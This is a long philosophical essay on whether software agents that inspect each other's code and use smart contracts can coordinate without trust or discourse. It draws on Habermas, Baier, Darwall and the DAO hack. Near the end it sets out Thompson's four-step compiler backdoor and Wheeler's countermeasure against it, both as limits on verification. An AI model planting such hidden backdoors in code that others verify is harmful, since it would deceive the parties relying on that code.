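A population in which half the agents demand 40 and half demand 60 is also stable. Both kinds average 40, while a newcomer that demands 50 averages only 35 because it clashes with every agent that demands 60. A quarter of meetings in this population end in court, and it cannot reach the equal split by small steps. Conventions can therefore select an equilibrium without shared norms, which favours the bypass claim, but that equilibrium may be wasteful.

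Both replies also require the agents to have something in common. A convention requires a history of similar dealings, which a buyer and a supplier from different industries may lack. A focal point requires them to see the problem in the same way. Suppose a clash would leave the buyer with 30 and the supplier with 10. Splitting the 100 equally gives each 50. Splitting the gain from avoiding a clash equally adds 30 to each side's fallback, so the buyer gets 60 and the supplier 40. Either split could be called equal, so each program's designer has to know which one the other designer had in mind.

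### What the parties must already share

Before any commitment can bind, the parties need to have settled four things.

- They need the same set of options. In the proof by Kalai and colleagues, both players must know in advance which code stands for which outcome. If one program counts the 100 before tax and the other after tax, two demands for 50 may not be compatible.
- They need a common language for their programs, which Tennenholtz assumes along with a computer that runs them. Somebody also has to reject commitments that make no sense together. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, so the newspaper would have to refuse them.
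- They need a channel through which each can verify what the other has submitted, such as a server that both trust.
- They need a time at which commitments become final. Most of the theorems assume that both sides commit at once, and a commitment race is what can happen when they don't.

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that some of these choices are harmless. They compare their rule for picking a result from the overlap to the choice of a programming language, since neither side should care which one they use as long as both use the same one. The two sides can settle such choices by talking or by following a published standard.

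The time of commitment is different, because a supplier that may commit a day earlier than the buyer can take 60. The set of options is different too. If the operator of a marketplace removes 60 from the permitted demands, demanding 50 is better than demanding 40 whatever the other side does, so both demand 50 and never clash. The operator has solved equilibrium selection by choosing the split itself, and a supplier that was hoping for 60 could reasonably ask the operator to justify that choice.

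## Trust, reliance and mutual recognition

A supplier that asks a marketplace operator why it is not allowed to demand 60 treats the operator as someone who owes it an answer. The supplier also depends on the operator's server, but nobody would ask the server to justify itself if it crashed. Philosophers who write about trust start from a similar distinction.

### The betrayal test

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier recalls that Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were only relying on his habits. For Baier, trusting people means depending on their goodwill, which makes betrayal possible.

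Katherine Hawley, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes, makes the same contrast with a shelf that gives way under a vase. But she doubts that goodwill explains it. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers. You have no complaint if there are none one day. If the two of you had talked about eating together tomorrow and you had said you were looking forward to it, you could expect an apology. The difference is that your colleague has now undertaken something. (Hawley calls this a commitment, but she means an obligation that someone takes on. It need not restrict their later choices as a deposit does.)

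Hawley's account suits the buyer and the supplier better than one that requires goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports the objection that people trust strangers without presuming any goodwill. It also reports the philosopher Richard Holton's point that a confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Requiring goodwill would also rule out trust between most programs, whereas a program might conceivably commit to doing something.

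The test of whether someone trusts something, rather than just relying on it, is whether it would be fitting for them to feel betrayed, since people can feel betrayed without good reason. Pöll (2024), in *Engineering the trust machine*, follows the philosopher Philip Nickel in taking people's anger at a faulty printer as a sign that they do more than rely on it. But someone can be angry with a printer without believing that it has wronged them.

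When a program that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect meets one that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate, the first program gets a payoff of 0. It had the other program's entire code, which ran as written, and nobody had made a commitment. By Hawley's standard, the supplier that submitted the first program has therefore lost money but was not betrayed and has no grounds for complaint.

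If the buyer had displayed one program and run another, the supplier could justly accuse the company of betrayal, because the company presented the displayed code as the code that would decide and knew the supplier would act on it. The supplier could hardly accuse the program, which promised nothing. The same applies to a hidden backdoor.

### What full verification leaves to trust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who could guarantee the other side's delivery would not need to trust them. Too much monitoring also displaces trust. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone trusts a driver to go straight home but then secretly follows the car all the way, and so no longer seems to trust the driver. Buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car is different, because it covers the loss without controlling the driver. A deposit that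 the supplier forfeits to the buyer for failing to ship does both, because it compensates the buyer and gives the supplier a motive to ship.

Baier thinks that trusting someone means leaving them some discretion. She imagines a husband who concludes that only fear of punishment keeps his wife at her duties. He then relies on a threat instead of trusting her, and it would be sensible for him to leave her almost no discretion. FairBot, the program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other side will, has no discretion, because its code determines whether it cooperates or defects. An agent dealing with FairBot still depends on the axioms used in its proofs and on the chip that runs its code, but it doesn't have to trust the program with anything.

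The trusted party again needs discretion when nobody has fully specified the task. A parent who sends a child to post a letter may not know that the authorities have sealed the mailboxes for the day, but trusts the child to bring the letter home rather than leave it on top of the box. Baier also trusts her plumber not to blow up the house, although she would never think of putting that in a contract. She could not list the acceptable ways to clear a drain unless she were a plumber herself.

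An article in The Hedgehog Review (2001) objects that the customer has confidence in a system that punishes bad plumbers, rather than trust in the plumber. Such a system may explain why the plumber doesn't plant explosives, but it explains less well why he chooses the method that suits her when she couldn't tell the difference.

Baier regards trust between parties to a contract as a limiting case, with little at risk, because the contract spells out what each side must do. Verified code reduces the risk further, but only for what its specification covers. Suppose a supplier's agent has to deliver goods, but the usual road is closed and the only other route might spoil them. A proof that the agent will ship the goods does not show that it will choose sensibly between shipping and waiting.

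Baier also proposes judging a relationship of trust morally by whether it would survive if each party knew what the other was relying on. The husband who relies on fear fails this test, because his wife would look for a way out once she knew. Two FairBots pass, because their cooperation depends on this knowledge. Baier warns that even healthy trust between people may not survive such inspection, and calls trust "a fragile plant". Programs can therefore be open in a way that might damage trust between people, although what they have is not trust.

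### What it means to recognise someone

Betrayal requires one party who can owe something and another who is entitled to complain. People give each other this standing through mutual recognition, which philosophers have explained in different ways.

G. W. F. Hegel argued in 1807 that people become fully conscious of themselves only when others recognise them, and that they are satisfied only by recognition from someone they recognise in turn. A master who forces a slave to acknowledge him gains little, because he does not think the slave's judgement counts. Axel Honneth, a later member of Habermas's tradition, distinguishes three forms of recognition: love, respect for a person's rights, and esteem for what they contribute. In his account, withholding recognition injures people's relation to themselves, and it's hard to see how FairBot could be injured in this way.

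Robert Brandom's reading of Hegel looks more promising for machines because it concerns what people do more than what they feel. *PreHegelian Stages in the History of Normativity* explains that, on this reading, people become selves by treating one another as having the authority to take on obligations and to hold others to theirs. Two companies that sign a contract do something similar, since each keeps track of what the other owes and accepts that the other may call it to account. Singh's scheme for agent messages records who owes what to whom, so it could provide the record-keeping for such a practice.

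Stephen Darwall concentrates on demands. In an example from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second-Person Standpoint*, a sergeant orders a private to do push-ups. If the order is valid, a private who ignores it has wronged the sergeant, not just made a mistake. The private's reason to obey comes from the sergeant's authority, not from any good the push-ups would do. Darwall adds that anyone who makes such a demand presupposes that the other person can accept it as a reason. By contrast, a buyer that submits a defecting program against FairBot makes a mistake, because it gets 1 instead of 2, but nothing in the payoffs implies that it has wronged the supplier.

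P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) describes how people express recognition in everyday reactions. If someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether they did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will resent it far more in the second case. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness belong to what Strawson calls the *participant attitude*. Someone who takes the *objective attitude* sees a person as something to manage, treat, train or avoid. They can talk and even negotiate with that person, but they can only pretend to reason with them.

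Strawson's account of excuses helps distinguish the two attitudes. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" are reasons not to resent a particular act, but they leave the person as responsible as anyone else. "He's only a child" is a reason to suspend resentment towards the person altogether. Strawson thinks people can take the objective attitude towards normal adults for a while, as a refuge or out of curiosity, but cannot keep it up. A program that only predicts and optimises can treat others this way indefinitely.

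### Reciprocity or matched prediction

Two FairBots are the best candidates for recognition without discourse. Each cooperates because the other would cooperate with it, and each would refuse to cooperate with a program that was going to exploit it. Hegel describes two selves that recognise themselves as recognising each other, and the proof that the FairBots cooperate is similarly mutual, because neither program's cooperation comes first.

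But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, whose choice does not depend on FairBot. FairBot therefore responds to the fact that the other program will cooperate, whatever the cause. This resembles an example from Faulkner's *Testimony and Trust*, in which someone arrives at work without keys and counts on a colleague who always comes in early. Faulkner calls this *predictive* trust and says that it can be disappointed but not betrayed. If the colleague also forgot her keys sometimes and counted on him in the same way, each would be relying on a prediction about the other, and neither would be obliged to let the other in.

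The same form of proof also makes two copies of CUPOD, the program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, defect against each other, so each gets 1 instead of 2. If that form were enough for recognition, the two CUPODs would recognise each other too. Enemies can recognise each other, but a form of proof that fits both cooperation and defection equally well cannot show that either program respects a claim the other has on it.

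David Gauthier had a similar idea about people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His agents are *translucent*, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with those it takes to be constrained too, and a *straightforward maximiser* defects whenever that pays. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the probability that two of them identify each other and cooperate, and q the probability that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for its own type. With the payoffs of the original trade, the averages are

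- 1 + rp − (1 − r)q for a constrained maximiser;
- 1 + 2rq for a straightforward one.

Constrained maximisers do better than the others if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r. When half the population is constrained, p must be more than three times q. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.2, constrained maximisers average 1.35 and the others 1.20. If q rises to 0.4, the averages are 1.25 and 1.40, so the others do better.

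Gauthier concluded that self-interested people have reason to become moral, at least towards others like themselves. But his agents recognise each other only in the sense of identifying what kind of agent the other is. Their calculation of whether to become moral depends on how accurately they can do this, and does not include anyone's right to make demands.

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Peter Danielson wrote such players as programs that could test how others would respond to them. He argued that a "reciprocal cooperator" does better than Gauthier's type because it also exploits unconditional cooperators, as does PrudentBot, the stricter relative of FairBot. Such a program cooperates only with those that would defect if it didn't, which looks like a response to bargaining power. By contrast, Darwall's private owes the sergeant obedience whether or not the sergeant could retaliate.

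A follower of Brandom might object that this requires something hidden inside the program, when recognition is a matter of practice. A richer program could come closer. The buyer's program might record what the supplier had undertaken, treat a warehouse fire differently from cheating, and resume trade once the supplier had made up for a breach. Even this would not be conclusive. A fire is weak evidence about the next order, so a good forecaster would also treat it differently from cheating. FairBot keeps no record of obligations and has no response to a breach, so "matched prediction" describes it fully.

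### Programs that can answer

FairBot gives no explanation when it refuses to cooperate. A designer could extend it to report, for example, that it checked every proof up to its limit and found none showing that the buyer would pay. The buyer could then simplify its code or include a proof with it, and the trade might go ahead. The report would be useful, but the reason it gave would be an output like any other, and if the buyer thought it a bad reason, that judgment would have no effect.

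Now suppose the supplier's program demands a deposit from every new partner but never posts one itself. The buyer's agent objects that each side is equally new to the other. What matters is why the program changes its rule, if it does:

- A program that gives way whenever a message contains the word "unfair" is not responding to a reason, and anyone can exploit it.
- A program that gives way when it calculates that a symmetrical rule would earn more is treating the objection as market information.
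- A program that gives way because it can find no justification for the difference that it would accept from the buyer gives the objection some authority, even when agreeing is costly.

Only the last program comes close to recognition as Darwall and Habermas understand it, because the buyer can demand a justification and the demand affects what happens. It is also harder to verify than FairBot, which is dependable because no argument can change its rule. If arguments can change a program's rule, the buyer has to check how the program responds to every argument it might receive, including bad ones from other customers.

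The two sides could deal with this by fixing the program's rule for the current order only, as companies do when they sign a contract for a year. The program could then still respond to reasons for changing the rule on later orders.

### Whether language models are communicative agents

Language models can already answer when someone asks them why, and they often change their stated view when someone objects. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, nevertheless denies that they are communicative agents in Habermas's sense. The argument runs roughly as follows:

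1. Each validity claim rests on a relation that the speaker has: truth on a relation to the natural world, rightness on one to a shared social world, and sincerity on one to the speaker's own inner life.
2. A model produces text from statistical patterns in what other people wrote, and has no such relations of its own.
3. It therefore performs like a competent communicator without having the competence.
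4. Communicative agents can also question and revise the rules they follow. Developers impose a model's rules from outside, and if they ban certain words, the model can neither use the words nor contest the ban.
5. Models are therefore not communicative agents. Monti calls them "linguistic machines".

A chatbot that could show which training sources had most influenced an answer would at least treat the user as someone entitled to an explanation. But the exchange would still be one-sided, because only the user could end the conversation convinced of something.

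An earlier paper, *AI Enters Public Discourse* (Monti, 2024), is a little more favourable to the models. The paper accepts them as authors that contribute to public discussion, with a competence derived from the people who wrote the texts they learned from. Habermas held that human minds develop by drawing on a shared store of meanings, and models are trained on much of the same store. A scientist observing from outside sees a person and a model as entirely different systems, but Monti writes that the difference is much subtler for someone talking with them.

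The second step of the argument fits a chatbot better than a supplier's agent. An agent that can query the stock database, book a truck and find out the next day whether the truck arrived has some connection to the goods it talks about. If the buyer disputes that the goods are in stock, the agent can check again.

The fourth step seems too strong. A model can argue against a rule in its instructions even if it cannot change the rule. The flight attendant in Habermas's example can't change the safety regulations either, and passengers can still ask her whether the regulations are justified. Monti could reply that the model's objection only continues patterns in human argument, without anyone reflecting on the rule. But then the fourth step depends on the claim that models have no inner life, as does the denial that they can be sincere.

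A claim to sincerity is much harder to test than a claim that the goods are in stock. Habermas lets listeners judge sincerity by later conduct, and researchers can measure how often a model does what it said it would do. A good record would show that the model is reliable, but a critic can accept that and still deny that the model means anything by what it says. Monti's case is therefore strongest on sincerity. Weak communicative action also requires sincerity, so it has the same problem.

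For Brandom, the answer would also depend on how others treat the model. At present, if a supplier's agent breaks a promise, the buyer seeks compensation from the supplier. The agent usually has no money of its own, and the supplier may replace it with a new version before the dispute is over. An agent that could take on debts and be held responsible for them over time would have a better claim to be a party to the deal, whatever went on inside it.

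If a supplier's agent is a communicative agent, it could wrong the buyer's agent by lying to it, even if no human ever read the messages. Apel's argument about what arguers presuppose would also apply to it if it argued with the buyer. If two such agents settled a delivery date by exchanging reasons, this would not be an example of the bypass claim, even if they then put the date into a smart contract.

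If the supplier's AI agent is not a communicative agent, a false message from it wrongs the buyer only because a person or company is responsible for it. Monti (2024) assigns this responsibility jointly to the people who develop, use and spread such systems. They should disclose that an AI wrote a text and check its claims, according to Monti. The buyer would then complain to the supplier's managers, who could owe the buyer an explanation even if their agent could not.

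Either way, a careful buyer would ask for much the same evidence, because even sincere parties, like Apel's two politicians, cannot be certain of each other.

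## Habermas on coordination without language, and code as a further case

In the second volume of *The Theory of Communicative Action*, Habermas describes how money and power coordinate people's actions in place of talk, and the conditions each requires to do so. A customer at a market stall, for example, can pay for apples without convincing the seller that she deserves them. Code that binds two agents looks like another substitute for talk, so his conditions can serve as a test for it.

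### Money in place of agreement

Habermas calls money a *steering medium*, something that coordinates people through rewards or penalties so that they don't have to agree on reasons. He took the idea from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who called money a very specialised language. *System and Lifeworld in Habermas's Theory of Law* (Baxter, 2002) sets out what Habermas kept of Parsons's theory and what he changed.

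Suppose the buyer and another customer both want the supplier's last 500 valves. Without money, the buyer would have to convince the supplier that its need is more urgent, and the supplier could dispute this. Money lets the buyer offer a higher price instead. The supplier accepts because it wants the money, and nobody has to settle who needs the valves more. Habermas calls the supplier's motive *empirical* because it comes from an expected gain or loss. He calls a motive *rational* when someone accepts a claim because of the reasons for it.

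Money can do this partly because a price puts the usefulness of very different goods on one scale that strangers can read. People can also hand over exact amounts of money and save the rest, so a buyer who dislikes an offer can wait or shop elsewhere. Money has no use in itself, but people accept it because they can exchange it for goods and because governments and banks back it, as gold once did. A claim in ordinary speech is backed by the reasons the speaker could give for it.

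A price determines who gets the valves, but it doesn't show whether they are made of the right steel. The buyer must still rely on the supplier's word for that unless it asks for proof.

### Why power needs more than money does

Habermas's other steering medium is power, as when an official gives an order. Power measures effectiveness in reaching a community's common goals, and it is backed by force. A company pays a tax demand, for example, because the state can force it to. But Habermas concedes that nobody can put a number on power or store it as safely as money. Officials cannot sell it either, because it belongs to their office.

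The most important difference between money and power is that people have to regard power as legitimate, while contract and property law are enough for money. Habermas explains that a buyer and a seller meet as equals and either can walk away, whereas someone who receives an order cannot, and the person who gives it may also decide which goals count as common. Those who have to obey must therefore be able to question whether the goals are in their common interest, though Habermas allows that a shared tradition might settle this without democratic debate.

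Money therefore replaces agreement more fully than power does. A single tax demand needs no discussion, but it relies on a system of offices, and people have to accept that system as legitimate. Baxter doubts that power should be classed with money, since Habermas finds more differences between them than similarities. The criticism seems fair, because an order from a legitimate office resembles the flight attendant's request to stop smoking, which Habermas counts as communicative.

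Parsons had proposed two more media, influence and "value-commitment", or moral authority. Habermas rejects both because they only shorten discussion and don't replace it. A manager who follows an engineer's advice may not ask for the reasons, but she trusts that the engineer could give them. The law also does not secure reputation or moral standing as it secures property and offices.

| | Typical situation | Why the other side goes along | What stands behind it | What secures it |
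|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | Buying and selling | An expected reward | Governments and banks, formerly gold | Contract and property law |
| **Power** | Giving orders | A threatened penalty | Force | Public law and legitimacy |
| **Influence** | Giving advice | Trust that the adviser has good reasons | Cultural tradition | No legal institution |
| **Moral authority** | Appealing to someone's conscience | Trust that the speaker could justify the appeal | Shared values | No legal institution |

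### Anchoring, and where replacement does harm

The last column of the table covers what Habermas calls a medium's *anchoring* in the lifeworld. The *lifeworld* is the background of shared culture, norms and personal abilities that people draw on when they talk. He also uses the word for the parts of society where people coordinate by talking, such as families and public debate. In what he calls *systems*, the economy and the state administration, the media of money and power coordinate people instead. In *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, a section of the volume's concluding chapter, he says that such systems can develop only if enacted law has first anchored their media.

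Habermas also describes the two systems as "norm-free", which Baxter calls plainly false if taken literally. Trade depends on legal norms, and companies impose rules of their own. Habermas admits that organisations could not reach their goals if their members never coordinated by reaching an understanding. The economy is therefore a poor precedent for coordination without any norms, but a better one for the narrower claim that two parties can trade without discussing norms at the time.

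Habermas thinks that replacing talk does harm only where people cannot hand a task over "painlessly". They can sometimes do so with the production and distribution of goods. He expects harm when money or bureaucratic power takes over passing on culture, raising children, or maintaining the ties that hold a community together. He calls this the *colonisation of the lifeworld*.

His main example is the welfare state, which gives people a legal right to income when they are ill or out of work. He considers this progress, but a distant office has to fit each person's situation into its categories, and neighbours may become less willing to help once the state does. Publicly provided therapy has a similar problem, because it is meant to make people independent but treats them as cases.

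Ordering components is part of producing goods, so by Habermas's standard it is among the safest activities in which to replace talk with code. A program that decided which families a town should help would be much closer to the boundary beyond which replacing talk does harm. Habermas presents this boundary as an assumption that researchers still have to test, so his theory alone cannot establish that a particular use of code is harmful.

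### Testing code against the conditions

Code replaces agreement even more fully than money does. Money and power give people a motive, but people still have to decide what to do. When a smart contract holds the buyer's payment, it pays once a delivery report arrives, and the buyer doesn't have to decide anything. If the supplier's program is FairBot, the supplier's managers don't have to decide anything about the order either.

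Code differs from money most in how it can be measured. A proof that one program will ship an order and a proof that another will keep records private have no common unit, so nobody can add them up or say which is worth more. A buyer also cannot save a commitment from one supplier and spend it with another. Blockchain tokens can be measured, saved and spent, but only because they are a kind of money. Code in general is more like contract law, which secures particular exchanges but is not itself exchanged.

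Code relies on different things depending on where it runs. A program on the supplier's server may rely on a chip and the company that certified the chip. A smart contract relies on cryptography, payments to people for maintaining the ledger, and many computers that each check the result. The owners of those computers must keep running the same software, and users have little reason to think about this as long as the owners do.

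Users must also find code legitimate when they cannot easily refuse it. Two companies that put a single order into a smart contract are like any buyer and seller, since each could have declined. People who have put their savings into a network find it harder to leave, and a change to the network's rules affects all of them. By Habermas's reasoning, whoever can make such changes holds something like an office. So does a marketplace operator that decides which demands agents may make.

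### The DAO

The DAO tested this in 2016. It was an investment fund without a manager on the Ethereum blockchain, and its members pooled their cryptocurrency and voted on how to invest it. A smart contract was supposed to make trust unnecessary. New Public's *The Blockchain Con Men*, by Primavera de Filippi, Wessel Reijers and Morshed Mannan, recounts how an attacker drained cryptocurrency then worth $55 million less than three months after the fund opened. The code ran as written, but the attacker used it in a way its developers had not intended.

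Many users called this theft and demanded a *hard fork*, a new version of the blockchain. It would be identical to the old one except that the drained money would go to a new contract, from which the fund's members could take back their share. Nobody could impose the change, because the people running the network's computers each had to switch to the new version themselves.

Other users objected that nobody should alter the ledger, whatever had happened. They accepted forks that made the software more secure, but not one that overturned a result. According to *Blockchain as a confidence machine*, the community tried to gauge opinion through Twitter polls, public forums and votes weighted by how much currency each voter held.

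The two sides never agreed, and the network split. The larger network reversed the theft, while the smaller one, Ethereum Classic, left the money where the attacker had moved it.

As long as the contract gave the results its users expected, they had no need to discuss whether it was legitimate. Once it gave a result that many of them thought unjust, they argued about whether the result should stand and who was entitled to change it. Habermas expects people to raise such questions about power, but not about an ordinary purchase. The dispute also showed that the contract relied on a ledger that was unchangeable only as long as enough people chose to run software that did not alter it.

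A split of this kind would affect a buyer and a supplier even if they had nothing to do with the fund. If their contract was on the network, each chain would now have a copy of it. They would have to settle which copy counted, since the code could not determine this.

### The case for keeping to the code

The people who kept the original chain disagreed. One user asked what the point of a blockchain was "if a 3rd party acts as judge and police". Their argument is strong, because a commitment is supposed to hold even when somebody later wishes it didn't. On their chain it held, at great cost to the fund's members. The original chain is therefore evidence that code can bind people even when many of them reject the outcome.

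The split also weakens the comparison with power, because both groups could walk away, as a buyer and a seller can. Those who rejected the reversal could stay on the old chain, and those who wanted it could move to the new one. But anyone whose customers had all moved to the other chain would have had much less choice.

But besides letting the code run, the defenders argued that changing the ledger would be wrong, and they expected others to accept this as a reason. Some of those who maintained the old chain may have agreed, while others may only have wanted the income. Because the history of the split does not record how many there were of each, we cannot use it to determine whether the chain survived on shared conviction or on incentives alone.

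### Confidence instead of trust

*Blockchain as a confidence machine* rejects the label "trustless" because the word describes only what is missing. The paper argues that blockchains produce *confidence*, a term it takes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann.

Like the philosophers who separate trust from reliance, they hold that only trust can be betrayed. Their examples in New Public are a slot machine and a friend who takes $1,000 in cash to the bank. Someone who trusts the friend knows she could run off with the money, and if she does, he will partly blame himself for choosing her. If the slot machine fails, he blames the machine or whoever maintains it.

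Confidence in Luhmann's sense is close to reliance, though he adds that confident people hardly notice the risk. A buyer that has studied the supplier's code but still worries about the chip relies on the code without having this kind of confidence.

Blockchains can give people good grounds for confidence. In early 2020, anyone who understood Bitcoin's rules could predict that the network would create 12.5 new bitcoins about every ten minutes, and no central bank could change that. But the prediction was reliable only if the people behind the network behaved as expected, and the paper names four groups that could have made it wrong.

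- Large operators include the biggest exchanges and *mining pools*, which are groups that combine their computers to add new entries to the ledger. In September 2019, three pools held nearly half of the computing power on Bitcoin, and two held nearly half on Ethereum. Anyone who controls more than half can undermine the ledger.
- A few core developers decide which changes go into the software.
- Users and holders of the currency can press for changes or resist them, often with conflicting interests.
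- Regulators can make a network easier or harder for established institutions to use.

In 2013, an incompatibility between two versions of Bitcoin's software accidentally split the network. The largest mining pools used their influence to end the split by jointly returning to the older version. This was convenient for users, but the pools had to make the decision themselves.

Influence can also work against users. Users of the social network Steemit elected the people who ran its blockchain, with votes in proportion to the currency they had locked up. In 2020 one of the founders sold a large holding to the entrepreneur Justin Sun, who, according to New Public, forced through a takeover despite the users' protests. The users had assumed that large holders would not use their votes this way, but the code did not prevent it.

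### Who fills the gaps

De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2025) conclude in *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?* that each new technology for dealing with strangers online has shifted the problem of trust without removing it. In the early 2000s, websites such as Facebook began policing their users, who then had to trust the websites. Blockchains were meant to remove that dependence, but their users depend on the people who run the network.

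Their most useful point for the comparison with money is that an organisation consisting only of smart contracts has no default rules for situations its programmers did not foresee. The code still produces some result in those situations, but nothing in it can determine whether the result was acceptable. A company's bylaws cannot cover everything its directors might do either, but the law gives directors general duties of loyalty and care, and a judge can decide afterwards whether they have broken them. Money also avoids this weakness, because disputes under contract law can go to court.

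Lawmakers have started to anchor blockchains in law, but only in part. The European Union's main regulation on crypto-assets covers companies that provide services but exempts fully decentralised services with no intermediary. Some networks have tried to anchor themselves in law. The cryptocurrency Dash uses a legal trust that lets the operators who maintain its ledger vote to appoint and remove a company's directors, and lets the network own property.

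An English lawsuit concerned what a network's developers owe its users. Craig Wright, who says he invented Bitcoin, claimed that somebody had stolen bitcoins worth £3 billion from his company, Tulip Trading. He argued that Bitcoin's core developers had a duty to change the software so he could recover the bitcoins. The High Court rejected this because owners could not realistically be said to entrust their property to "a fluctuating, and unidentified, body of developers". The Court of Appeal held that such a duty might exist, since only the developers can repair faults in the software.

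The two courts' disagreement matters here because de Filippi and colleagues use "trust" broadly. Users may expect miners not to collude because an attack would ruin the value of the miners' own coins. This prediction about incentives doesn't make miners answerable to users, and it doesn't support the relocation claim. But if developers owe it to users to repair faults, they are answerable to users, who can demand repairs as well as expect them, and feel betrayed if the developers refuse.

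### A theory about human societies

These disputes involved only humans, and so did the societies that Habermas studied. He traces how trade and government slowly separated from everyday life, starting with small tribes organised almost entirely by kinship. He also thinks that people need a lifeworld because they have to grow up, learn norms and inherit a culture. In his early work, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he traced human knowledge to interests "anthropologically deep-seated" in the species. In *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, he uses the same phrase for the structures that his mature theory examines. He finds these structures in the intuitive knowledge of competent members of modern societies.

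This suggests an objection to applying his conditions to agents, since programs have no childhood or family and do not have to hold a community together. Habermas's account therefore gives no reason to think that a medium used only by programs must be anchored in a shared understanding, or that programs would lose anything by coordinating entirely through code.

The best reply is that this is true of programs, but they do not form a society of their own. The supplier's agent sells real components on behalf of a company. It receives money that human law secures, and the network it uses exists because people choose to maintain it. If every member of The DAO had been an AI agent, people would still have decided whether to reverse the theft. So Habermas's conditions apply to the institutions that the agents use, even if not to the agents themselves.

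That reply would not cover agents that traded only with one another, using resources and computers they controlled themselves. Their rules would leave gaps, as every set of rules does, but the agents could deal with those gaps without exchanging reasons. The Ethereum community got past its disagreement by running two versions of the ledger, without resolving it. Programs could do the same whenever their rules did not cover a case, each joining whichever version paid it more.

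## The bypass and relocation arguments, premise by premise

Programs that each join whichever version of a ledger pays more can get past a disagreement without exchanging reasons, which favours the bypass claim. But somebody wrote those programs and decided what the ledger records, which seems to favour the relocation claim. To find out how far each claim holds, we reconstruct the argument for it, using premises from writers who were mostly answering other questions.

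### The bypass argument

1. To coordinate, agents need only well-grounded expectations about what the others will do, including how the others will respond to them.
2. Inspection and enforced commitments can supply these expectations without any agent taking a statement as sincere or holding another accountable.
3. The presuppositions of discourse bind only those who raise claims that are open to reasons.
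4. Agents that rely on inspection and enforced commitments can therefore coordinate without those presuppositions.

The premise about expectations is standard in game theory, and ARIA's thesis comes close to the premise about inspection. The premise about discourse follows from Apel's own reasoning, since only someone who asserts something can commit a performative contradiction.

If coordination just means that agents fit their actions together so that each can rely on the others, it's hard to deny that expectations are enough. Heath points out that in games with several equilibria, payoffs alone don't determine what each side should expect. But once both sides expect an even split, they can divide the money, so his point doesn't refute the claim. A follower of Habermas could fairly object that this definition of coordination leaves out whether either side agrees with the arrangement. The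 argument therefore covers only fitting actions together, not reaching agreement.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) holds that agents also have to understand each other's intentions and the norms of communication. It argues that when agents overuse a shared resource, the problem is social and better protocols will not solve it. But it lists incentives among the remedies, and a protocol can change incentives. Suppose ten agents share a well, and a contract sets the fine for overdrawing higher than the value of the extra water. If the meter is accurate, no agent gains by overdrawing. Getting ten owners to adopt the contract is harder, and that part of the problem is social, as the paper argues. *The Post-Turing Condition* (2026) is closer to the bypass claim. It denies that machines create meaning but predicts that they will align their actions without settling on shared meanings.

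Two FairBots show that inspection *can* supply the expectations. Doing without accountability is harder, because people usually hold each other to account when something goes wrong. Promise theory, which describes a system by what each part promises about its own behaviour, suggests an alternative. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) advises anyone who depends on an agent to arrange a substitute in case it breaks its promise, and calls blaming the provider useless. If a buyer has two suppliers that each fail independently on 5% of orders, both fail on one order in 400, and the buyer doesn't need an explanation from either. The substitute doesn't help, though, if both suppliers run the same faulty software.

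A critic could accept that the presuppositions bind only those who raise claims, but reply that an agent raises a claim whenever others treat its output as a message. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws on two views of communication. For Luhmann, a communication succeeds when the receiver makes sense of it, whatever went on inside the sender. For Brandom, meaning depends on a practice of giving and asking for reasons, which the paper argues Luhmann's account presupposes. The objection doesn't apply to FairBot if it treats the other agent's code as a mechanism whose behaviour it can work out, rather than as a message. But an agent that runs FairBot and also tells the buyer that the goods are new has raised a claim, so the bypass argument covers its decision to ship but not its statement.

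### The relocation argument

1. Every verification rests on something the protocol does not verify, such as a specification, a reading of the code, a key or a device.
2. Other than by force or luck, people or agents can settle disputes over these things only by giving reasons.
3. Giving reasons has the presuppositions of discourse.
4. The presuppositions therefore move to whoever settles the disputes.

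De Filippi and colleagues have published a similar conclusion, but about trust rather than discourse. Habermas and Apel both hold that giving reasons has presuppositions. The premise that only reasons can settle disputes is a reconstruction, and it is the most doubtful of the three.

### The regress of verification

People write programs as source code, and another program, called a compiler, translates this into the machine code that runs. A compiler is also a program, so an existing compiler has to translate each new one. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how to exploit this:

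1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Change it again so that, whenever it translates its own source code, it inserts both changes.
3. Translate this compiler once and install the result.
4. Delete both changes from the source code.

Anyone who reads the source code now finds nothing wrong, but each new compiler still has the hidden changes. Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves, and added that the trick would be even harder to detect in the instructions built into a chip.

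Suppose the corrupted compiler instead targets the supplier's shipping program and alters it so that it never ships the goods. The buyer reads the program's source code, compiles it, and compares the hash of the result with the one in the supplier's attestation. If both companies use the same corrupted compiler, the hashes match even though the program won't ship the goods.

David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation describes a countermeasure in which the buyer translates the compiler's clean source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the installed compiler has not been tampered with, the final version should match it bit for bit. Thompson's changes would show up as a difference, unless the unrelated compiler contains them too. An attacker therefore has to corrupt two compilers instead of one, but the buyer still has to assume that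 nobody has done so.

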